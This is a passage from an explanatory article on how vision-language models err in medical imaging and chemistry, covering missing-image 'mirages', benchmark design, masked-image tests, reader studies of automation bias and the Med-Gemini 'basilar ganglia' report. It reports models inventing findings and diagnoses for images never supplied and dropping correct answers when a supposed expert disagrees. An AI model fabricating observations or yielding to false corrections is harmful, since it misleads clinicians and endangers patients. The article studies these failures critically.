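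Small changes to the prompt made mirages more common. When Asadi and colleagues added a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. Stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rates. The models' consumer apps detected missing images more often than their APIs (the interfaces that other programs use), but this advantage disappeared when the prompt mentioned an attachment. A hospital program that writes its prompts automatically could easily mention an attachment even when the upload has failed.

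In a separate experiment, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a medical image without providing one, 200 times for each of five types: a skin mole, an ECG (a trace of the heart's electrical activity), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Common invented diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. The experiment covers only one model, and its prompt asked for a final diagnosis, which probably made the model more likely to name a disease than a neutral question would have.

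Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation for both the mirages and their bias towards disease. Standard training pairs each question with the right image, so how a model behaves without an image does not affect its training penalty. They suggest that the model answers as if it had been given the sort of image the question implies, which tends to be one with a noteworthy finding. More training data of the same kind would not correct this, and developers would have to include examples where the image is missing.

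### Why GPT-5 scored 9% in OpenAI's test

OpenAI's own missing-image test gave a rate of 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. This test and the Stanford one differ in almost every respect, so the large gap between their results doesn't mean that one of them is wrong.

OpenAI used only questions about scientific charts. Making up a plausible value for an unknown chart is hard, whereas a model trained on many normal chest X-ray reports can easily write another. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to report when inputs were missing.

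The settings and prompts also differed. Asadi and colleagues ran some of the GPT models with reasoning switched off, while OpenAI's 9% is for a model that reasons before it answers. In its main test, the Stanford team sent most questions as written and changed some ambiguous ones only by adding a short instruction to use the image. In follow-up tests, it found that adding a single sentence can make a large difference.

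OpenAI counted answers that it classed as deceptive, whereas Asadi and colleagues counted every reply that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. Under the second rule, a reply that only declined to give medical advice could count as a mirage, although it described nothing. To find out how often its own system will describe a missing scan, a hospital would have to test that system with the prompts and settings it uses.

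### How much accuracy remains without the images

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six established benchmarks, three medical and three general. For each model and benchmark they calculated a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

The four models in this test were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

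For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 (43.8%) of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without the images. With the images, it answered 61.5% correctly, so its mirage score is 43.8 / 61.5, or 71%.

The score looks high partly because some guesses are right by chance. MicroVQA's questions have answers from A to E, so random guessing should get about 20% right. A model that had no useful information without the images would still have a mirage score of 20 / 61.5, or 33%. To remove this effect, one can subtract the chance rate from both accuracies:

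corrected score = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance) × 100%

GPT-5.1's score then falls from 71% to 57%. The next table applies the correction to the two medical benchmarks for which the study gives exact counts. MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, also has five options per question.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Mirage score (%) | Corrected for chance (%) |
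|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |

Chance matters even more for yes/no questions, and the study used 430 of them from VQA-RAD. If a model gets 75% right with the images, guessing at random without them gives a mirage score of 67%. This may be one reason why the medical benchmarks seemed so easy to answer without the images.

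Even after the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept more than half of their above-chance accuracy, but Gemini 3 Pro kept much less. Its figures also conflict with a central claim of the study, that accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy added by images for every model and benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images on MicroVQA and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points. These figures come from a later part of the study, so they may be from a different run.

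Some of the remaining accuracy probably comes from familiarity with the tests. The team's prompts named the benchmark, and on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate when the prompt included the name than when it didn't. The researchers take this as a sign that models have learned patterns from these public datasets, and perhaps some of the test questions.

### Guessing, and a model that never saw an X-ray

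Asadi and colleagues removed the images from three benchmarks and tested GPT-5.1 with and without an instruction that said the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower with the instruction on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of the 30 subjects and higher in five.

The team concludes that a model acting as though it has an image can use hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when openly guessing. That is possible, but they did not examine the model's internals, and the extra instruction could also have made it more cautious. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess to find and remove questions that don't need the image. Under either explanation, this method will miss some of them.

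To see how well a model could do with text alone, the researchers trained a "super-guesser" on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays, with all the X-rays removed. They used Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with 3 billion parameters and no image encoder. On ReXVQA's held-out test, the super-guesser beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described what the X-rays supposedly showed.

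The comparison is unfair to the radiologists, who had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source. But no amount of practice should let anyone win a test of image reading without seeing the images. We can learn a lot from this result about ReXVQA's questions, but very little about how the frontier models answered them.

### Filtering the questions with B-Clean

B-Clean is the Stanford team's method for making an existing benchmark depend more on its images. The researchers run every model they want to compare without images. They then remove each question that any model got right and test all the models on the rest with the images restored. They can also train a text-only model to find more questions to remove.

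With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this removed about three quarters of each benchmark. MicroVQA shrank from 1,042 questions to 240, and MedXpertQA-MM from 2,000 to 514. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA and from 65.5% to 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

The share of questions that B-Clean removes overstates how many can be answered from the text alone. If three models each guess at random among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. B-Clean would therefore remove almost half of a benchmark whose text contained no clues, and adding more models would remove more. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves other problems in place and supports only comparisons among the models used in the filtering.

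GPT-5.1's 15.4% is below the 20% expected from random guessing, but the low score is partly a result of how the team chose the questions. The filter keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image, so the model would score zero if it gave the same answers with the image.

The study's figures show that GPT-5.1 does use images. It got about 641 MicroVQA questions right with images and 456 without, so it got at least 185 right only with the image. Just 37 of these are in the filtered set. B-Clean discarded the other 148 or more because another model had answered them correctly without the image, perhaps by luck.

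A model may invent a chest X-ray when there is none and still read a real one, so the mirage rate on questions without images does not measure the error rate on questions with them. Asadi and colleagues claim that current benchmarks often can't show whether a model used the image, not that models never use images. In the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues tested, images raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain.

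### Hiding the part that matters

In an experiment closer to hospital use, the image is present but no longer supports an answer. *MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on altered versions of 300 cases, which came with their original questions from public collections of medical images. Two radiologists wrote the answer options and the false premises, and marked the region of each image that held the answer. A senior radiologist settled disagreements. A fourth radiologist, from another institution, took the test without having seen it before.

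Each question had five options, one of which was a refusal or a correction, depending on the question. In the masked version, a grey rectangle covered the relevant region, so the refusal was the right answer. Other questions left the image intact but contained a false premise. One question was about the size of a pneumothorax (air around the lung) on the left, but the X-ray showed one at the top of the right lung. GPT-4o chose a size, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the option that corrected the side.

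Jiang and colleagues' "silent-failure rate" covers only the questions with false premises, where the image is intact. The masked images come closer to testing for silent failure when evidence is missing. All values in the table are percentages except the composite score.

| Reader | Original questions right | Silent failures on false premises | Correct refusals, masked images | Mirrored images right | Composite score |
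|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3 | 5.8 | 86.5 | 90.7 | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7 | 22.0 | 41.7 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0 | 22.3 | 13.5 | 69.7 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0 | 37.2 | 28.1 | 75.7 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0 | 36.8 | 49.0 | 66.7 | 61.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | 55.3 | 31.5 | 12.0 | 53.3 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
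| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.3 | 62.8 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 31.0 |

GPT-5.5 did best of the models on masked images but still failed to refuse about half the time. The models could choose to refuse, unlike in OpenAI's strict-format test, so allowing a model to report missing evidence does not solve the problem by itself. Answering may sometimes have been reasonable, because the effects of a large lesion can extend beyond the rectangle, but the radiologist refused 86.5% of the time on the same images.

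False premises misled the models more often in higher-risk cases. Claude Opus 4.7 failed on 4.2% of false premises in the lowest-risk cases, such as questions about the type of scan, and on 28.4% in the most urgent cases. GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 14.1% to 68.9%. The radiologist's rate also rose, from zero to 12.2%, so the urgent cases were probably harder too.

The gap between the composite scores of 83.3 and 69.2 leaves out the largest difference in the table. The composite is the harmonic mean, an average that gives extra weight to the lowest value, of scores for capability, safety and grounding. Grounding is meant to reward using the relevant region and refusing when it is hidden. If R is accuracy when only that region is visible and M is accuracy when the region is masked, the formula is:

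grounding = ½ × [(R − M + 50) + M] = ½ × (R + 50)

M cancels out because no model in the test reached the formula's limits of 0 and 100 on the first bracket. The radiologist's 45-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 on masked images therefore adds nothing to the difference in their composite scores. A perfect reader would get only 75 for grounding and 90 overall, so the radiologist's composite score of 83.3 was 6.7 points below the maximum.

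Jiang and colleagues also masked the region in stages for 80 of the cases. As the grey area grew from nothing to the whole region in three steps, GPT-5.5's refusal rate rose from 2.5% to 8.8%, 25.0% and 58.8%. With the whole region covered, Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 57.5% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 42.5%. On the X-ray with the pneumothorax, Gemini 3 Flash most often gave the same answer at every stage, including when the pneumothorax was completely covered.

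When the team removed the image, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the original questions fell from 75.0% to 5.3%, whereas GPT-5.1 kept most of its accuracy in the Stanford study. Random guessing among five options would give 20%, although Jiang and colleagues call 5.3% roughly chance. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.5 usually chose the refusal option, which counted as wrong because the scoring still used the original answers. The Stanford prompts insisted on an answer and didn't add a refusal option. The radiologists had also removed questions whose wording gave the answer away. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell less without the images, from 77.0% to 36.0%.

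The same scoring problem affects a test with blurred images. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on questions that require the image fell from 65.9% to 4.1% under the heaviest blur, below the 9.1% it scored with no image. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model treated the blur as evidence and gave confident wrong answers. The model may instead have refused to answer more often, which would be sensible when an image is that blurred.

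The models in MedVIGIL date from April 2026 or earlier, and Jiang and colleagues turned off reasoning where they could and asked for single-letter answers. Newer models that reason before answering might refuse more often. The human baseline also comes from only one radiologist.

### Turning and mirroring scans

In most people the liver is on the right, so a model can answer many questions about its position from memory. Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (*Your other Left!*, 2025) prevented this by randomly rotating and flipping slices of abdominal CT scans. They then asked models whether one structure was above, below, left or right of another in the image, and told them to answer from the image rather than from anatomy. The correct answers were split evenly between yes and no.

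GPT-4o, Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro all scored around 50%, no better than chance. On the left-right questions, 50.6% of GPT-4o's answers were correct for the image, but 75.7% matched normal anatomy. Pixtral showed the same pattern more weakly, at 50.8% and 57.4%. Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro were close to chance on both measures, so there is little sign that anatomical knowledge caused their errors.

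In a further experiment, Wolf and colleagues placed letters on the two structures and asked GPT-4o about their relative positions. Its accuracy was about 60% when the question named the organs as well as the letters, and above 85% when the question asked only whether one letter was below or beside the other. GPT-4o could therefore judge positions in a CT image fairly well, but naming the organs made it less accurate.

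This experiment can't show how often a model puts a finding on the wrong side in an ordinary report, because doctors don't normally receive CT slices at random angles, and "left" in a radiology report means the patient's left, not the picture's. All four models are also old, and the GPT-4o version dates from August 2024.

MedVIGIL's mirrored images provide newer figures but measure laterality less directly. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 66.7% when the images were mirrored, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 78.7% to 72.3%. Mirroring changes the correct answer only when the question depends on the side. If a tenth of the questions did, a model that got all of them wrong after the flip would lose at most ten points overall. The drops are therefore compatible with a high error rate on those questions. The radiologist also lost 4.6 points. Mirroring reverses any side marker too, so a careful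 reader who notices the backwards letter could reasonably name the original side and be marked wrong.

### When the user disagrees with a correct answer

Text can also override an answer after the model has given it. Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, tested six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,151 questions about radiology and pathology images. Whenever a model answered correctly, they challenged it with a false alternative in three separate conversations. They attributed the false answer to a senior radiologist in one, a unanimous panel of five radiologists in another, and the latest professional guidelines in the third.

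The table shows how often the models kept their correct answers on VQA-RAD.

| Model | Senior radiologist (%) | Panel of five (%) | Guidelines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS2 | 21.5 | 32.6 | 36.8 |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 22.4 | 4.2 | 15.1 |
| MedVLM-R1 (medical) | 3.8 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| MedGemma (medical) | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen3-VL changed every correct answer under every kind of pressure on all three datasets. Its initial confidence was high. On VQA-RAD, the average probability it assigned to its original answers was 91%, compared with 94% for MedGemma.

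A panel of five radiologists is usually more reliable than a small model, so deferring to the panel would often make the model more accurate. The experiment used only false corrections, so it can't show whether the models accept true corrections more often than false ones. It does show that these models can't serve as an independent check. If a doctor tells Qwen3-VL that a finding is on the left, the model will probably agree, whatever the scan shows.

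Aranya and Desai also claim, on thin evidence, that models that hallucinate less give way more. They measure hallucination through the model's uncertainty when the image is blurred, not by counting false statements, and they weight their measure of giving way by the model's confidence. A confident model that always gives way will therefore score well on the first measure and badly on the second almost by definition. For Qwen3-VL on VQA-RAD, the score for giving way is 0.915, almost the same as its average confidence. The correlation across the six models is not statistically significant.

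These results don't give a rate for large commercial models. MedVIGIL's related test, which uses false premises, shows that such models also accept untrue statements about an image. But a false detail in a question is a different kind of pressure from an expert rejecting the model's answer.

### When the case history points the other way

Doctors usually send a scan with the patient's history, which can help or mislead whoever reads it. Sinha, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *The Image Was Normal. AI Saw a Heart Attack*, describe two cases in which they believe the history misled every model. They published the article through Mercor, a company that supplies datasets to AI developers, and it ends by advertising those datasets.

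The first case is a 56-year-old man with discomfort in his upper abdomen after a spicy lunch. His blood tests and ECG were normal, and the intended answer was acid reflux. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered five times. In all 30 runs, they reported signs of a heart attack that the ECG did not show. GPT-5.5 recommended emergency treatment every time.

In the second case, a 12-year-old wrestler had a rash, tiredness and sore muscles after a trip that included hiking. Mercor's intended answer was the antibiotic cephalexin for an infected insect bite, but the models chose doxycycline for Lyme disease in all 30 runs. When Sinha and colleagues removed the history and showed the models only the photograph, the models chose the intended answer in 21 of 30 runs, so the history affected their decision.

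Mercor reports no such test for the ECG, so it is unclear whether the history caused the error or the models can't read that ECG. The models might have reported a heart attack from the trace alone.

A different difficulty in the rash case is that a history of hiking, fatigue and muscle pain is real evidence for Lyme disease, and the Lyme rash does not always form the familiar bull's-eye. A doctor would also give weight to the history, though a model may give it too much. Mercor's claim that the models ignored the image is also too strong. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned cephalexin in every run with the history, and in one it noted that the bull's-eye was missing, but it still chose doxycycline.

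Thirty runs on one case measure how consistently the models fail on that case, so they can't establish how often the models fail on others. The two examples come from MedXpertQA-MM-Pro, a dataset Mercor designed to be difficult, and the company gives no error rate for the whole set. Still, removing the history while keeping the photograph is a useful design. The rash result is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that a clinician's misleading explanation made Gemini 2.5 Pro miss more false statements on PET/CT scans.

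## Whether people notice the errors

The small models that Aranya and Desai tested gave up correct answers when a supposed expert disagreed. Doctors can do the same when a computer gives a different answer. Relying too heavily on an automated system is called automation bias. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, also describes the opposite, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information from an algorithm. A doctor who checks a model's output has to avoid both.

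### When the advice is wrong

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

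*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar test on brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 scans, with and without an AI tool's markings. Some markings were false alarms, including ones on harmless variations in artery shape.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents (doctors training to become radiologists). ChatGPT wrote 15 fictional breast cases, and two radiologists checked them. For each case, a resident saw an estimate of the cancer risk that was either reasonable or wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

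| Experiment | Readers | Measure | Comparison (%) | With wrong advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | Correct category | 79.7, correct advice | 19.8 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced | Correct category | 81.3, correct advice | 24.8 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced | Correct category | 82.3, correct advice | 45.5 |
| Aneurysm study | Inexperienced | Scans rated normal | 63.3, no AI | 23.3 |
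| Aneurysm study | Moderately experienced | Scans rated normal | 60.0, no AI | 46.7 |
| Aneurysm study | Very experienced | Scans rated normal | 63.3, no AI | 63.3 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | Correct next step for the patient | 77.3, correct advice | 45.3 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced residents | Correct next step for the patient | 90.7, correct advice | 89.3 |

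Less experienced readers were more easily misled in all three experiments. The early-stage residents chose the right next step in 92% of the cancer cases when the estimate was correct, but in 48% when it wrongly suggested a low risk. They also trusted the wrong estimates more, with a median confidence rating of 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 1 for advanced residents.

The experiments had different results on how well experience protects a reader, possibly because Dratsch and colleagues built up trust first. The very large errors in the residents' test may also have been easier to notice. That test used written descriptions of the findings instead of images, so it measured how residents weigh a risk estimate but not whether they would look at a scan again.

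The drops in accuracy in the mammogram study probably overstate the harm from wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, specifies that the starting accuracy of about 80% is for readers who received correct advice. That advice may have raised their accuracy, so the drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers could reflect both the loss of useful help and the effect of misleading advice.

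Agreement with a wrong AI suggestion doesn't always mean that the suggestion caused the error, because a difficult case can mislead a doctor and a model in the same way. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which did not involve scans, physicians who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Physicians who couldn't see it did so in 19 of 47, and the difference was not statistically significant.

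The aneurysm study avoids this problem because its readers also rated the scans without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal without the AI's false alarms and 7 of 30 with them. This is good evidence that the false alarms changed their judgement, although the numbers are small.

The review for ultrasound specialists describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. The general disclaimers developers attach to their models may therefore offer little protection.

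### Explanations and trust

Most of these experiments gave readers a category, a number or a mark on the image, but a vision-language model can also explain its answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* Image Challenge, the quiz on which Jin and colleagues had found flawed explanations from GPT-4V. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists had to write a diagnosis without a list of options.

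A control group worked alone. The other groups received GPT-4's unedited output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step explanation (a reasoning trace). The table's last column gives a range where the rate depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy (%) | Radiologists' gain over the control group (points) | Wrong diagnoses the radiologists also gave (%) |
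|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75 | 5.0, not significant | 25.0–30.6 |
| List of five | 65 for the top diagnosis | 2.5, not significant | 63.3–80.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 80 | 12.2 | 30.4 |

Radiologists who saw a reasoning trace gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 about 30% of the time, no less often than those who saw a single diagnosis (last column). This does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors.

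The larger gain may have come partly from better advice, since GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly with a reasoning trace and 15 without one. When the researchers counted only cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the trace had no significant advantage. They point out that this restriction also removes cases in which the advice made the most difference.

Of the formats, the list of five did worst at preventing errors. Radiologists may have trusted it more because doctors write similar lists. However, GPT-4 didn't get the same cases wrong in every format, so differences between those cases could also explain some of the result.

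A reasoning trace also isn't proof that the model used the image, since Gemini 3 Pro wrote one for a molecule it was never shown.

Many people worry that fluent, confident wording makes readers less critical. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Spitzer and colleagues varied the format of the answers, not how confident they sounded. Their radiologists did much better with reasoning traces than with lists, and length alone doesn't explain the difference, since the traces averaged 189 words and the lists 209.

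AI output can make a reader more confident in a diagnosis without changing it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents rated mammograms, saw an AI's output and could then revise their ratings. Some changed a rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked. When residents changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. In such cases, the AI's output may seem to confirm the diagnosis even though nobody has looked at the image again.

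### When assistance helps

The effect of an assistant on a reader's overall accuracy depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If e is the share of advice that is wrong, R is the reader's accuracy with correct advice and W is the accuracy with wrong advice:

accuracy with assistance = (1 − e) × R + e × W

Inexperienced readers in the mammogram study were correct 79.7% of the time when the advice was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy would be 62% if 30% of the advice were wrong, as it was after the first ten mammograms, but 77% if only 5% were wrong. If they scored 70% without help, the advice would improve their overall accuracy as long as less than about 16% of it was wrong. These calculations assume that the 79.7% and 19.8% figures stay the same however often the advice is wrong, but readers who rarely see an error may check less carefully.

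*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), the largest test in ordinary hospital work, found that radiologists documented X-rays faster when a model drafted the reports. At a US health system with 12 hospitals, they spent an average of 160 seconds documenting each of 11,980 X-rays with the model's drafts, compared with 189 seconds for a matched set they had read earlier without the model.

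The radiologists made 31 word changes for every 100 words in the typical chest X-ray draft, and 63 in drafts for other parts of the body. Many of these changes may have been stylistic, so the counts don't show how many errors the radiologists caught.

In a blinded review of 800 reports, half of them written with the model, other radiologists found no difference in accuracy. This is fairly reassuring, although the reviewers agreed unanimously on only 61% of the reports. The number of reports later corrected also barely changed, from 16 to 17, but this is weaker evidence because a report is corrected only if somebody notices the error.

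Huang and colleagues identified 33 cases of unexpected pneumothorax serious enough for a radiologist to alert the patient's doctors, and the model's drafts missed nine of them. The 33 cases come from the radiologists' own reports, so they can't include any pneumothorax that both the model and the radiologist missed.

AI drafts can also help less experienced radiologists. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts wrote reports with an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own. Scores for the edited drafts also varied less, which suggests fewer very poor reports. A senior radiologist reviewed every report before doctors used it.

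A language model can improve radiologists' diagnoses overall and still lead them to make some wrong changes. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* gave radiologists written descriptions of MRI findings and let them revise their diagnoses with help from the language model DeepSeek-R1. They changed 128 of 500 diagnoses, 104 of them correctly and 24 incorrectly. The incorrect changes affected about one in 20 of all the diagnoses.

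Radiologists reject many AI reports when asked to judge them. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, three thoracic radiologists rated reports without knowing who or what had written them. They disagreed seriously with 43.0% of the reports from the medical model Lingshu, 16.8% of those from MedGemma and 5.3% of those from AIRead. They also disagreed seriously with 13.9% of the reports by other radiologists, so an objection to an AI report doesn't always mean the model made an error.

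*MRI2Rep* (2026) mixed 40 AI-written liver MRI reports with 60 original ones and showed them to two radiologists along with the scans. One radiologist accepted 75% of the AI reports and 95% of the originals, and the other accepted 70% and 100%. The gap was smaller in a chest X-ray study cited in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review. Readers in that study accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports.

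Acceptance rates don't show what share of errors reviewers caught. Measuring that share would require reports with known errors. Reviewers who only have to judge reports may also be more careful than a radiologist with a long list of scans to finish.

### The "basilar ganglia" report

An error in a Google paper shows that even many expert readers can miss a mistake in plain text. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) introduced Med-Gemini, a group of medical models, and included an example report that one of them wrote from a head CT. The report listed an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is an area of tissue that has died from a lack of blood, but no body part is called the "basilar ganglia". The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help control movement, while the basilar artery supplies the brainstem.

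Google presented this finding as a success because the original radiologist had not reported it. The caption warned that the model could mischaracterise or hallucinate findings. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals had reviewed it before publication. Google didn't directly explain how the error passed review.

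Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the mistake and told Google. The company changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post without announcing the change, and employees told Moore it was a typo. After he publicly criticised the edit, Google restored the original wording and added an explanation. The current caption in *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* by Corrado and Barral (2024) calls "basilar" a common transcription error that the model learned from its training data, and says the report's meaning is unchanged.

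The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* dates the case to 6 May 2024, when the paper appeared. The paper still contained the error when The Verge published its article in August 2025.

Google's explanation is plausible. If it is right, the model found a real abnormality and gave it the wrong name, rather than inventing a finding or misreading the scan. But the explanation implies that doctors repeatedly missed the same mistake in the reports used for training. Other experts took the error more seriously. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge that he thought a hallucination was much more likely than a typo.

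Readers could catch this error without the scan because the term itself was wrong. A sentence that said "left" instead of "right" would still read normally, so a reviewer would have to check the image to find the error.

Like OpenAI's examples from GPT-4V, this one case can't provide an error rate. It became public because a neurologist happened to notice a mistake in an example that Google chose to show. To learn how often people miss such errors, researchers would need to know how many flawed reports experts read and how many errors they noticed.

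Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, asked Google's MedGemma model about an X-ray of a patient with a rib problem. The model identified the problem when her question included the patient's age and sex, but when she asked only what the X-ray showed, its answer was that the chest was normal. A patient could easily ask the shorter question and would have no obvious reason to doubt the answer. The reader studies above tested radiologists and residents, so they don't measure how often patients would notice such an error.

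Errors can also become harder to notice once they enter a patient's record. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the US hospital group Providence, told The Verge about a note in which someone had mistakenly recorded a positive cancer result as negative. An AI tool read the note and kept repeating the error. A false statement from a model could spread in the same way.

### The cost of checking chemistry

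To check a model's output, a chemist has to compare it with the drawing. The time chemists spend preparing benchmark answers gives a rough idea of how long this might take.

For RxnExBench, Sun and colleagues report an average of 230 minutes to annotate one screening table and 339 minutes for one substrate scope, or about 20 minutes per reaction for both types of figure. Across all 266 figures, these averages add up to 1,183 hours, which matches the team's reported total. The averages therefore seem to include the work of everyone involved with a figure, not the time one chemist needs to read it.

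Annotating a figure from scratch involves a lot of work that a checker can skip. The annotators had to draw a box around each molecule, redraw the structures in a chemical drawing program and fill in an average of 142 fields for each screening table or 248 for each substrate scope. A checker can compare the finished record with the figure.

A checker still has to search the whole figure for reactions that the model left out and work out what each "R" stands for. Even so, checking should take less than 20 minutes per reaction, but the annotation times don't show how much less.

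MolRecBench-Wild comes closer to testing whether people notice errors, because software drafted the molecular structures and chemists corrected them. Yang and colleagues' 47 annotators spent 152 person-days preparing 5,029 drawings, or about 15 minutes per drawing, assuming eight-hour days. That time includes labelling the difficulties in each image and at least two rounds of quality checks. Samples that failed a check went back for more work.

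The software also helped these chemists by placing each atom in the same position as in the original drawing, which made the two easier to compare. Chatbot users usually lack this help, and a SMILES string gives no positions. The strings for aspirin, CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O, and the misread version, CC(=O)Oc1cccc(C(=O)O)c1, are hard to tell apart by eye. A drawing program can turn the string back into a picture, but the picture may be rotated or arranged differently from the original.

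Even expert checking will not produce a perfect database. The outside chemists who took the RxnExBench test didn't match every reference record, so a checker might sometimes change a correct database entry.

A chemist who starts from a plausible draft may also be more likely to accept its errors, as inexperienced radiologists were when given wrong suggestions. Annotation times can't show how often this happens. Researchers could measure it by planting known errors in the drafts and comparing the results with those of chemists who start from the drawing alone.

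## Automatic checks for errors

Checking answers by hand takes time and still misses errors, so researchers have built software that estimates which answers are wrong. A person can then check those first, or the system can withhold them.

An error detector's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of right answers it does not flag. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 80 of the wrong answers, but also 90 of the 900 right ones. The reviewer therefore gets 170 flagged answers, only 47% of which are wrong, and misses the 20 errors among the other 830.

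The detector is still useful, because only 2.4% of the answers that pass are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers. But the value of a flag depends on how often the model is wrong. If only 1% of the answers were wrong, 99 of the detector's 107 flags would be false alarms.

Many papers instead report the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

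### Asking the same question several times

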